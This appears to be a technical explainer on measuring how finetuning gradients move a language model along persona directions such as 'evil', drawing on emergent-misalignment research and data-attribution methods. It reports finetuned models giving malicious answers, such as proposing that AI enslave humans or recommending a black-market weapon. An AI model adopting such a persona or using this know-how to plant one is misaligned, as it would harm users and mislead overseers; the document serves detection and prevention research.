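# How the gradients of finetuning data move a language model toward or away from a behavioural feature

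## Background: feature directions, gradients and finetuning

Finetuning is further training of a language model after its main round of training. A developer collects a few thousand prompts, pairs each with a response, and adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble those responses. This is inexpensive and usually works, but it can change the model much more than the developer intended. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers had finetuned on wrong answers about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank first.

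Developers mostly find such side effects by testing the finished model. Some researchers now look for them earlier, in the gradients, the derivatives that determine how each training step changes the weights. This works because some behavioural traits seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the model's internal activations. Anyone with access to the weights can compute a dataset's gradients and compare them with such a direction before training.

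### The residual stream and the training loss

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that many of the relevant studies use, has 28 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next.

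Supervised finetuning on prompts and responses minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to honesty or malice. Training makes the given responses more likely, by whatever change in the weights does that readily.

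Implementations differ in which tokens count toward the loss. OpenAI's finetuning service counts only response tokens. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while finetuning it on malicious answers. It counted prompt tokens as well.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

To lower the loss, a training program needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Backpropagation computes this with the chain rule, starting at the loss and working back through the layers. On the way it passes through the residual stream, and there it yields the activation gradient

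gₜ = ∂L/∂hₜ

where hₜ is the residual-stream vector of token t at some layer. The activation gradient has as many entries as hₜ itself. It points in the direction in which a small nudge to hₜ would raise the loss fastest, so its negative, −gₜ, is the nudge that would lower the loss fastest.

The weight gradient follows from it. Take a weight matrix W that reads an input vector xₜ and adds Wxₜ to the residual stream. The derivative of the loss with respect to W is then

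∂L/∂W = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ

For a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, each token contributes to the weight gradient the activation gradient where the matrix's output enters the stream, multiplied by the matrix's input at that token. The formula for a matrix deeper inside a layer is similar but has more factors from the chain rule.

The optimiser, the rule that changes the weights, uses only the weight gradient. The model computes hₜ afresh for every text rather than storing it. As Grant and colleagues point out, training changes the activations only indirectly, through the weights. The activation gradient therefore describes a change that would help on one token, but the weight update may not produce that change because the same weights are used for every token.

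Plain gradient descent subtracts the weight gradient times a small constant, the learning rate, but almost no one finetunes a language model this way. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with tiny but steady gradients thus moves about as far as one with large steady gradients, and the first step uses little more than the sign of each weight's gradient. Adam therefore moves the weights in a different direction from plain gradient descent. Theory still tends to assume the plain rule. Grant and colleagues, for example, relate activation gradients to changes in activations under standard gradient descent, but trained their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly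 at each step.

Most of these studies also avoid training the full set of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds on:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 64 means training about half a million numbers instead of the sixteen million in full finetuning. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Grant and colleagues used rank 64 with α = 128 on all the linear modules, and a run on 4,681 malicious examples took about fifteen minutes on one GPU.

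### Feature directions and persona vectors

A feature direction for a behaviour is a direction v in the residual stream such that the larger the projection of the activation h on v, the more the model shows the behaviour. The assumption that such directions exist for traits like malice or sycophancy is called the linear representation hypothesis. The simplest way to look for one is to average the activations from text that shows the trait and subtract the average from text that doesn't. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a difference of two means, which one can then rescale to unit length. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), people often use "difference of means" loosely for methods that compute something else, such as the leading principal component of the paired differences.

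A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the recipe in 2025, and Grant and colleagues followed it in this way for "evil":

1. The model answers a set of questions that give the trait room to appear. It answers each one under the system prompt "You are an evil assistant.", followed by one of five more detailed instructions, and again under "You are a helpful assistant."
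2. A second language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. A pair stays in only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. The researchers record the residual stream at every layer for the answers that remain, and average over the response tokens, leaving out the prompt.
4. They subtract the mean for the neutral answers from the mean for the evil ones. This gives one vector per layer.

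*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the layer where adding the vector had the most effect on behaviour, which is layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The recipe varies between papers. In *Persona Matters* (2026), the second system prompt asks for the opposite of the trait and the judge also discards incoherent answers, whereas Grant and colleagues used a neutral second prompt. Two groups' "evil" vectors may therefore differ somewhat. Each vector also picks up anything else that separates the two sets of answers, such as a theatrical tone or the fact of following an odd instruction, and the filter in the second step doesn't remove these differences.

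A difference between two averages shows only a correlation. To test for cause, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the residual stream as it writes, and check whether its behaviour changes. If adding the "evil" vector makes an otherwise unmodified model malicious, the later layers must respond to that direction in a way that produces the behaviour. The test needs a control because adding any large vector disturbs a model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a random direction moved the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, though this was a small check with a single random seed.

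Steering is crude, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes makes responses incoherent or cuts them off. A successful test also covers only the forward pass. It shows that the model can express the trait through v, but it doesn't show whether training on a given dataset would produce the trait through v. Even so, persona vectors were soon used to score training data and, when added during finetuning, to keep a model from learning the trait.

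### Emergent misalignment

This topic became urgent in 2025, when a team led by Jan Betley finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The team built these pairs from an existing dataset, with requests like "Write a function that copies a file" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. It proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a bored user to look in the medicine cabinet for expired pills. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

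*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that finetuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, had no such effect. The educational control is more informative because it uses the same vulnerable code as the original insecure-code dataset and changes only the apparent reason for writing it. The flawed code by itself therefore can't account for the malicious behaviour.

However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the educational framing used as a control removes most but not all of the effect, and treats the control as "a graded quantity, not a floor".

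How often the finetuned models misbehave depends on the questions. According to El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026), a report on the study's publication in Nature, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 20% of cases, against 0% for the original, and the later GPT-4.1 reached 50%. Betley's original suite has only eight questions, all open-ended, some of which come close to inviting harmful answers. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the paper's own alignment benchmark, by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods), and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

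How misaligned a finetuned model appears also depends on the context in which it is tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models finetuned on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard test at every mixture, but under a system prompt about coding it gave misaligned answers, and gave them more often when its training had included more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed much the same pattern. A single misalignment percentage is therefore a poor summary of what finetuning has done to a model.

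*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) replicated the basic effect with the eight original questions in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and the much newer Qwen3.5. Findings about the details are less robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples removed the misalignment almost immediately, but then traced most of this result to a difference in response length between the two datasets. With matched lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

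Finetuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o generate wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics, and finetuned a copy of the model on each set. Every set produced more misalignment than the insecure code did. They tested the models on 44 of Betley's prompts with a stricter grader, which did not count a mere wish for more power as misaligned.

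### A direction for misalignment

If many kinds of bad data lead to the same broad malice, perhaps they move the model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. They took a difference of means over the activations of misaligned models and obtained a vector that could both induce and reduce misalignment. Models finetuned on different datasets yielded nearly the same vector, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors are parallel, and two random vectors with thousands of entries have a cosine near 0.)

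Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how far this similarity holds. Soligo and Turner's high figures came from datasets in which a user seeks advice. On Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, Li and colleagues confirmed that bad medical and bad financial advice give similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format accounted for part of the difference. When they rewrote the bad medical advice as code with the same content and finetuned a Qwen model on it, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.46 with the direction from the original advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the activations of the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, whereas removing that model's own direction reduced it.

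It seems that similar datasets share a direction, but that no one has yet shown a universal one. A direction taken from bad medical advice may therefore be the wrong one for measuring the gradients of a code dataset.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million latents, learned from GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on its pretraining data. They ran the original and finetuned models on the 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their activation rose after finetuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top thousand and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

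The strongest of the ten latents responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the others relate to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment almost completely in models finetuned on insecure code, and less so in those finetuned on bad legal advice. The rise in this latent's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the finetuning domains the researchers examined. The activation rose even when only 5% of a dataset was bad and the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still zero.

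Different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten latents, so these findings don't reduce misalignment to one direction. The mixture for insecure code differed most from the others, which fits what Li and colleagues found by other means. The OpenAI team acknowledges that its setting was easy, because the team already knew which misbehaviour to look for and the finetuning was brief. The approach also works on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Finetuning on bad data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

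All of these comparisons need the finetuned model, but finding the directions often doesn't. A persona vector can come from the model before finetuning, and OpenAI's dictionary came from pretraining data. The gradients can also be computed before finetuning, with one forward and one backward pass over the dataset and no weight updates. Projecting −gₜ onto v gives the gradient component along the feature. If the component is positive, moving the activation slightly along v would lower the loss, and the component is amplifying. If it is negative, moving the activation slightly in the opposite direction would lower the loss, and the component is attenuating.

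That number may not predict how the finished model will change, because all tokens share the same weights, the optimiser doesn't follow the gradient exactly, and training continues for hundreds or thousands of further steps. Can one tell from a dataset's gradients, before training, which way the model will move along a given direction?

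## From one gradient step to movement along a feature

In one small step of plain gradient descent, every token of the training text contributes to the movement of a given activation. By the chain rule, each contribution is that token's activation gradient multiplied by a matrix that depends on the model. The gradient component along the feature omits these matrices, so its sign reliably predicts the direction of movement only when they are fairly simple.

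### The change in an activation after one step

Let θ be the vector of all the model's weights and η the learning rate. Let hₜ be the residual-stream vector of token t at a given layer. The Jacobian Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂θ is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of hₜ with respect to every weight. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it has about 3,600 rows and several billion columns, so it is too large to write out, but it is easy to reason about.

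Grant and colleagues get from the weight gradient to the activation in three steps:

1. Gradient descent changes the weights by Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ.
2. Weights up to the chosen layer affect the loss only through the residual stream at that layer, and later weights don't affect hₜ at all. For the weights that matter, the chain rule therefore gives ∂L/∂θ = Σₛ Jₛᵀgₛ, with one term for every token s of the training text.
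3. A small change in the weights moves the activation by Δhₜ ≈ JₜΔθ.

Putting these together,

Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ JₜJₛᵀgₛ

The term with s = t is −η JₜJₜᵀgₜ, the effect of the token's own gradient. If this were the only term and JₜJₜᵀ were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the activation would move exactly along −gₜ, and the gradient component would always have the right sign. But Grant and colleagues point out that a transformer always has the other terms. In a text of 300 tokens, each activation moves under its own gradient and those of the 299 other tokens.

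A single weight matrix shows what the products JₜJₛᵀ can look like. Suppose training changes only one matrix W, which adds Wxₜ to the residual stream at the chosen layer. Its weight gradient is Σₛ gₛxₛᵀ, so one step changes its output for token t by

Δhₜ = −η Σₛ (xₛ·xₜ) gₛ

Here each product is a number, xₛ·xₜ, times the identity, so it only rescales a gradient. An update from one token carries over to tokens whose inputs to W point in similar directions and doesn't affect tokens whose inputs are orthogonal to its own.

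Weights in earlier layers are more complicated, because their effect on hₜ passes through the layers in between, which can change its direction. The residual stream limits this somewhat, because it also carries changes from early layers directly to the chosen layer. Matrices that feed into other matrices within a layer have no such direct route.

*The Affine Divergence* (2025) derives the same mismatch for affine layers, which multiply their input by a matrix and add a bias, so it isn't specific to language models. For a single input x, the change in the output from updating the matrix and bias is ‖x‖² + 1 times the change that steepest descent on the output itself would make. A longer input therefore gets a larger correction for the same error. The paper treats this as a flaw of gradient descent. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) had already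 described the mismatch as unavoidable in affine layers and suggested that it may partly explain why normalisation helps training.

### The same step on a new prompt

Developers mostly care about prompts that are not in the training data. To get the effect on a token of a new prompt, replace Jₜ with that token's own Jacobian, J′:

Δh′ ≈ −η Σₛ J′Jₛᵀgₛ

This sum contains no gradient from the new token, so the training step affects that token only through the products J′Jₛᵀ. These products measure how much the weight changes that help with a training token also move the new one.

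The same product is central to a more general theory of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses how learning one example changes a network's log-probabilities on another. To first order, the change is −η times a product of three factors. One is the gap between the network's current prediction and the label on the example it is learning. Another is the product of the two examples' Jacobians, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which works as a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the network. The third converts a change in the network's raw outputs into a change in log-probabilities. The formula for Δh′ has the same form, but it uses activations instead of outputs and doesn't need the conversion.

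Ren's demonstration on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shows how much the effect of a training step depends on the kernel. One large step on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of "4" when the network was given a 9 but barely changed its prediction for a 0, even though the training example's gradient was the same in both cases.

The gradients of other examples can outweigh an example's own gradient. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and followed its predictions for individual training examples. For a hard example, such as a mislabelled one, the prediction first moved toward the true class and away from its given label, because many similar examples with correct labels pulled it there. Once the network had learned those examples, their gradients shrank, and the prediction turned toward the wrong label. Cross-token terms could have the same effect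 on an activation in a language model.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also derive the product J′Jₛᵀ, but they start from influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects some chosen quantity. They call the product M, and the effect of a training example along v depends on vᵀMg. They then set M to the identity, which leaves v·g. This is, up to sign, the gradient's component along the feature.

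They do so to save compute, since M requires Jacobians and v·g does not. The shortcut is reasonable, but anyone who uses a gradient component to make predictions about new prompts is making the same assumption. Because vᵀMg is the projection of g on Mᵀv, a researcher who knew M would get the correct comparison by measuring the gradients against Mᵀv instead of v.

### When the gradient component has the right sign

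Four conditions together are enough for the gradient component along the feature to give the sign of the real movement:

- JₜJₜᵀ is close to a positive multiple of the identity. This is stricter than necessary for a single feature. It is enough that JₜJₜᵀ maps v to a positive multiple of itself, whatever it does to other directions.
- The cross-token terms are small. They can also be large and harmless, if most tokens push the same way along v and the products between them don't reverse the push.
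- The Jacobians on the new prompts resemble those on the training text. The condition is most doubtful for emergent misalignment, where the training text may be code and the test a conversation about something else.
- The steps are small. The error of the first-order formula grows with the square of the learning rate, and after many steps both the gradients and the Jacobians have changed.

Ren relies on a weaker assumption than constant Jacobians: when examples are ranked by how strongly a given example influences them, the ranking stays roughly the same during training. In the MNIST network, the ranking of the digits was fairly stable after the first thirty or so epochs, although the size of the kernel still changed a lot. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts beyond the first step. However, the sign along one particular direction could still change while the ranking stays stable, and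 a digit classifier is very different from a language model.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights. LoRA changes the products JₜJₛᵀ in a way that one can work out for the first step. Because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, the gradient for its matrix A is zero too, and only B moves. For a matrix that writes directly to the chosen layer, the number xₛ·xₜ then becomes

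(α/r)² (Axₛ)·(Axₜ)

With Grant and colleagues' settings, the factor in front is 4. The matrix A starts out random and compresses each input to 64 numbers, so it only approximately preserves the similarity between inputs. Two inputs with a cosine of 0 typically have a cosine of around 0.12 or −0.12 after compression, so LoRA can couple tokens that full finetuning would keep separate.

### A case where the sign is wrong

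A model with two-dimensional activations is enough to show how the sign can fail. Let h = AWx, where training changes W, and A is a fixed matrix (not LoRA's):

A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]

W represents an early layer, and A represents everything between that layer and the point where researchers measure h. The input x has length 1, and the feature direction is v = (1, 0).

Suppose that the negative activation gradient, the downhill direction for h, is d = (−0.2, 1). Its component along v is −0.2, so the gradient is attenuating. Gradient descent, however, acts on W rather than on h. It changes W by

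ΔW = η Aᵀd xᵀ, where Aᵀd = (−0.2, 0.9)

and h then moves by

Δh = A ΔW x = η AAᵀd = η (0.25, 0.9)

The component along v is now positive. Training on this example strengthens the feature although the gradient is attenuating.

This happens because A mixes the two coordinates. The data mainly push the second coordinate of h up. Gradient descent raises it by raising the second coordinate of Wx, and A adds half of that increase to the first coordinate of h. This side effect is larger than the data's small push to lower the first coordinate. In Kowal and colleagues' terms, M is AAᵀ, so the direction to measure against is AAᵀv = (1.25, 0.5). The projection of d on it is 0.25, which is correct.

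The activation still moves roughly in the direction of the gradient, with a cosine of 0.89 between Δh and d. Only the small component along v has the wrong sign. Components along persona vectors are typically much smaller than this one, so even a slight mixing of directions could reverse their sign.

On another input x′, the movement is

Δh′ = η (x·x′) (0.25, 0.9)

With x = (1, 0), an input of (0, 1) gives no movement. An input of (−0.6, 0.8) gives a movement of η (−0.15, −0.54), so the same training step weakens the feature on that input.

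The optimiser also matters. Adam's first step depends mainly on the signs of the gradients, so the first column of ΔW for x = (1, 0) becomes η (−1, 1) instead of η (−0.2, 0.9), and h moves by η (−0.5, 1), away from v. With Adam, the raw gradient component therefore happens to have the right sign.

### One step on a real model

Grant and colleagues checked the relation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 100 sequences of "evil" training data, and for each one they:

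1. computed the negative activation gradient −gₜ at every token and layer;
2. updated all the model's weights with one step of plain gradient descent on that sequence alone, at a learning rate of 0.0001;
3. ran the updated model on the same sequence and recorded the change Δhₜ in every activation;
4. computed the cosine between −gₜ and Δhₜ, and the cosine of each with the "evil" persona vector, the "sycophantic" one and a random direction.

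The cosine between −gₜ and Δhₜ was positive. Grant and colleagues conclude that −gₜ and Δhₜ are not equivalent in practice, but that the gradient still provides meaningful information about the change.

This positive cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algebra nearly guarantees it. Take the dot product of −gₜ with Δhₜ and sum over the tokens of the sequence. By the first-order formula, the sum is

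Σₜ (−gₜ)·Δhₜ ≈ η ‖Σₛ Jₛᵀgₛ‖²

which is a squared length and so can't be negative. This holds for any model and any text, as long as the step is small and the measurement is on the sequence that the step trained on. The average of the cosines weights tokens differently from this sum, so it could in principle be negative, but it would be surprising. In the two-dimensional example, too, d and Δh agreed well while the component along v had the wrong sign.

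The cosines with the "evil" vector are more informative, because the algebra does not fix their sign. In a separate measurement on 200 of the sequences, the gradient component along this vector was amplifying throughout the layers, but the measured change had a positive cosine with the vector only in the later layers. The step therefore did not produce the early-layer increase along the "evil" direction that the gradient indicated.

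This may not matter much for forecasting behaviour, because each layer has its own persona vector, and the early ones may have less to do with malice than the vector at layer 20, where steering works best. But the conditions for a reliable sign do fail somewhere in a real model, even on the data used for the step, so they may not hold at a new layer or for a new trait.

The check also differs from actual finetuning in ways that probably make the match look better than it would be. It measured the change on the training sequence, but the worry about finetuning is how it affects other prompts, where the squared-length argument doesn't hold. Each step used a single sequence, while the group's finetuning runs combined each sequence's gradient with those of 31 others in every update. Those runs also used AdamW and LoRA rather than plain gradient descent on all the weights. Repeating the check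 with the real optimiser on held-out prompts would take little compute and would better test whether gradient components can predict the first step.

### Reading a cosine of 0.01

The gradient components reported in this literature are tiny. On 200 sequences of strongly "evil" data, the cosine between −gₜ and the "evil" vector at layer 20 averaged 0.0122, which corresponds to an angle of 89.3 degrees.

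For a single token, a cosine of 0.0122 could easily arise by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With about 3,600 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.017, so a random vector would often have a cosine larger than 0.0122.

Random cosines, however, tend to cancel when averaged over many tokens. Even if each of the 200 sequences counts as only one independent draw, the average of 200 random cosines would typically differ from zero by about 0.0012. The observed average is ten times that. The evidence is the consistency of the sign over a large amount of text.

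But consistency alone isn't enough, because the gradients of different tokens are not independent. If they share a common direction, any fixed vector that has a small positive cosine with that direction will also have a consistently positive cosine with the gradients. If all the gradients were parallel, their average cosine with a randomly chosen vector would typically have a magnitude of around 0.017, however many tokens were averaged, so 0.0122 would be unremarkable.

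Grant and colleagues addressed this by computing the same average for a random vector of the same length as the "evil" one, and it came out near zero. But a single random vector gives only a rough idea of how much the average varies across random directions. Once the gradients are available, projecting them onto a few hundred random directions takes almost no extra compute and would show how often chance produces an average of 0.0122.

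A random direction is also a rather lenient control because, according to *How to guess a gradient* (2023), gradients in a trained network lie largely in the same subspace as its activations. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of gxᵀ to a weight matrix, where x is an input activation. Backpropagation multiplies later gradients by the transpose of that matrix, so the added part contributes a vector along x. The argument assumes plain gradient descent and small initial weights. In the paper's experiments, the subspace spanned by the main components of the activations consistently captured the true gradients better than a random subspace did, across various network depths, widths and stages of training.

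A persona vector is a difference between average activations, so it lies in the activation subspace too. A random vector lies mostly outside that subspace, so the persona vector could have larger cosines with the gradients for reasons unrelated to malice. If, say, the gradients and the persona vector both lay within the same 400 of the 3,600 dimensions, a typical chance cosine for a single token would be 0.05. A stricter control would use vectors made in the same way as the persona vector but from text that differs in some irrelevant respect, or persona vectors for unrelated traits.

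The averaging method can also change the sign of the result. Grant and colleagues' main measure is the average of the tokens' cosines, which counts every token equally, whereas tokens with larger gradients contribute more to the weight update. Suppose nine tokens have gradients of length 1 and a cosine of 0.01 with v, and a tenth has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of −0.02. The average cosine is 0.007, which is amplifying, but the summed component along v is 9 × 0.01 − 10 × 0.02 = −0.11, which is attenuating.

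One can instead average the gradients first and then take one cosine. This usually gives much larger numbers, because whatever varies from token to token cancels before the comparison. Grant and colleagues used this measure on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and found 0.19 for a "pirate" vector and data written in pirate speech. That figure is on a different scale from the 0.0122 for "evil", so comparing the two doesn't show that the pirate data push harder.

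Nor does the size of the cosine say much about how strongly a model will acquire the trait. Using the average of the tokens' cosines, Grant and colleagues measured the "evil" component in three further models before training:

| Model | Gradient component along "evil" | "Evil" score after finetuning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0186 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0112 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 | 90.9 |

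In these data, the sign of the gradient component indicates the direction of the behavioural change, but its magnitude doesn't indicate how large the change will be. The component for the Llama model was less than a fifth of that for Qwen3-4B, yet the two models were about equally malicious after the same kind of training. The scores are all near the top of the scale, which may hide real differences.

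### Gradient component, one-step change and finetuning shift

Discussions of gradients and traits easily run together three different measurements.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Result for ordinary "evil" training in Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient component along the feature | Project −gₜ on v, using the model before any update | Average cosine of 0.0122 at layer 20 |
| Measured change after one step | Update the weights once, run the same text again and project Δhₜ on v | Positive cosine only in the later layers |
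| Finetuning shift | Train to the end, then compare the activations with those of the original model on the same text | +5.7 along the "evil" vector at layer 20 |

The gradient component has an exact meaning that involves no training at all. If one adds a small multiple ε of v to the residual stream at every position, the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes:

dL/dε = Σₜ gₜ·v

When this sum is negative, the model would fit the data better if the feature were slightly stronger. But a change in the weights won't necessarily strengthen it.

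The change after one step depends on the weights, and thus on the optimiser and the text used to measure it. Researchers can measure it directly with one update and a second forward pass, without assuming anything about Jacobians. Its size scales with the learning rate, so they are mainly interested in its direction.

The finetuning shift is the sum of hundreds of such steps. For the run on "evil" data, Grant and colleagues compared activations on the training texts and scaled the "evil" vector to length 1. The original model's average projection onto this vector was −22.9, and finetuning raised it by 5.7. The zero point of a raw projection is arbitrary and only differences between models are meaningful, so the negative starting value doesn't mean that the original model was the opposite of evil.

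The gradient component and the finetuning shift can have opposite signs in the same model. During the undefended run, the gradient component fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. The finished model scored above 90 out of 100 for evil, yet its gradients on the "evil" data had become slightly attenuating because it had already learned to fit the data along this direction. A gradient component is informative about a finetuning run only if one measures it on the model before that run.

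## Scoring training data against a feature direction

To clean up a dataset before finetuning, a developer needs to score each example and remove the worst. Kowal and colleagues describe six such scores, ordered from most to least compute. The first is the influence function, the fourth is the gradient component along the feature, and the last is a single dot product between an activation and v. Each step from one score to the next saves compute or makes the question more precise, but also loses something. The step from the gradient component to the projection difference is more of an analogy than an approximation.

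### Influence functions

Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate. For a neural network, let θ̂ be weights that minimise the average training loss, and let one example z count slightly more than the others, by an extra weight ε. The minimum then moves. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

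dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the weight gradient of z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of z on φ:

I(z) = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z from a dataset of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss on z has the gradient (1, 1), and the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Upweighting z then moves the weights at rates of −0.1 and −10, because the other examples constrain the first weight much more strongly than the second. A plain gradient step on z would move both weights equally.

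Usually φ is the loss on a test answer, such as a malicious reply from the finetuned model. A negative influence then means extra weight on z makes that reply more likely. But *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

The Hessian for a single 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 256 trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each weight matrix separately and estimates its curvature mainly from two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues, was the first work to combine EK-FAC with influence functions and to apply influence functions to language models of at least 810 million parameters.

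Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoided the Hessian in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Their method, TracIn, adds up the estimated drop in loss on a test example each time the optimiser uses a training example z. Each drop is the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' weight gradients, which in practice the method computes only at saved checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they gave a tenth of the training images a wrong label. TracIn found over 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions restricted to the last layer found less than half.

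Influence functions also rely on assumptions that finetuning breaks. Their derivation requires a loss with a unique minimum and a training run that reached it, but many finetuning runs stop after one pass over the data. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that the method uses only the final model, so it can't measure what each example did during training. Garima and colleagues raise a problem that particularly affects data cleaning. If a dataset contains near copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each copy looks harmless even when together they have a large effect.

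### From a test answer to a feature direction

A test answer represents a trait poorly because it also contains particular words and topics. Kowal and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-7B after finetuning on biased and conspiratorial opinions. When asked about taking revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law in passing. They grouped the training data by sparse-autoencoder features and used an influence function to find the groups that most influenced this reply. The highest-ranked groups were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

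Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the test loss with the activation along the feature, f = v·h(x′), where x′ is a test text:

I_v(z) = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

For the same revenge question, the top groups were now about slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalypse and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the misaligned training examples.

A positive value now means that extra weight on z strengthens the feature, whereas for the test loss a negative value means more of the unwanted reply. From Concept Influence onward, the equations in the paper omit the minus sign. As printed, they would give the lowest scores to the examples that strengthen the feature most. The filtering experiments had effects in the expected direction, so the error is probably only in the write-up, but anyone who implements the printed formulas will need to restore the minus sign.

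Setting H to the identity leaves −∇f·∇L(z), which is the first-order effect of one gradient step without the learning rate factor. This score still contains the matrix M. Setting M to the identity as well leaves −v·g, the gradient component along the feature. The next two scores use no gradients. The table gives all six scores with their signs restored. In it, h̄(y) is the average activation over the tokens of the training response y, and h̄(y′) is the same average for the model's own response y′ to the same prompt.

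| Score | Formula | Sign for "more of the trait" | What the step gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −∇L(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) | negative | Actual retraining |
| Concept Influence | −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) | positive | Everything about the test answer except its activation along v |
| Hessian set to the identity | −∇f·∇L(z) = −vᵀMg | positive | How the rest of the data resist the change |
| M set to the identity | −v·g | positive | The test text, and the route through the shared weights |
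| Projection difference | v·(h̄(y) − h̄(y′)) | positive | The loss and its derivatives |
| Plain projection | v·h̄(y) | positive | The comparison with what the model would have written |

The first two scores in the table need a finetuned model. Kowal and colleagues used the finetuned model's replies with the highest trait scores as their test texts. Researchers can use this kind of influence score to explain a training run and improve the next one, but not to predict problems before the first run. The last three scores need only the original model.

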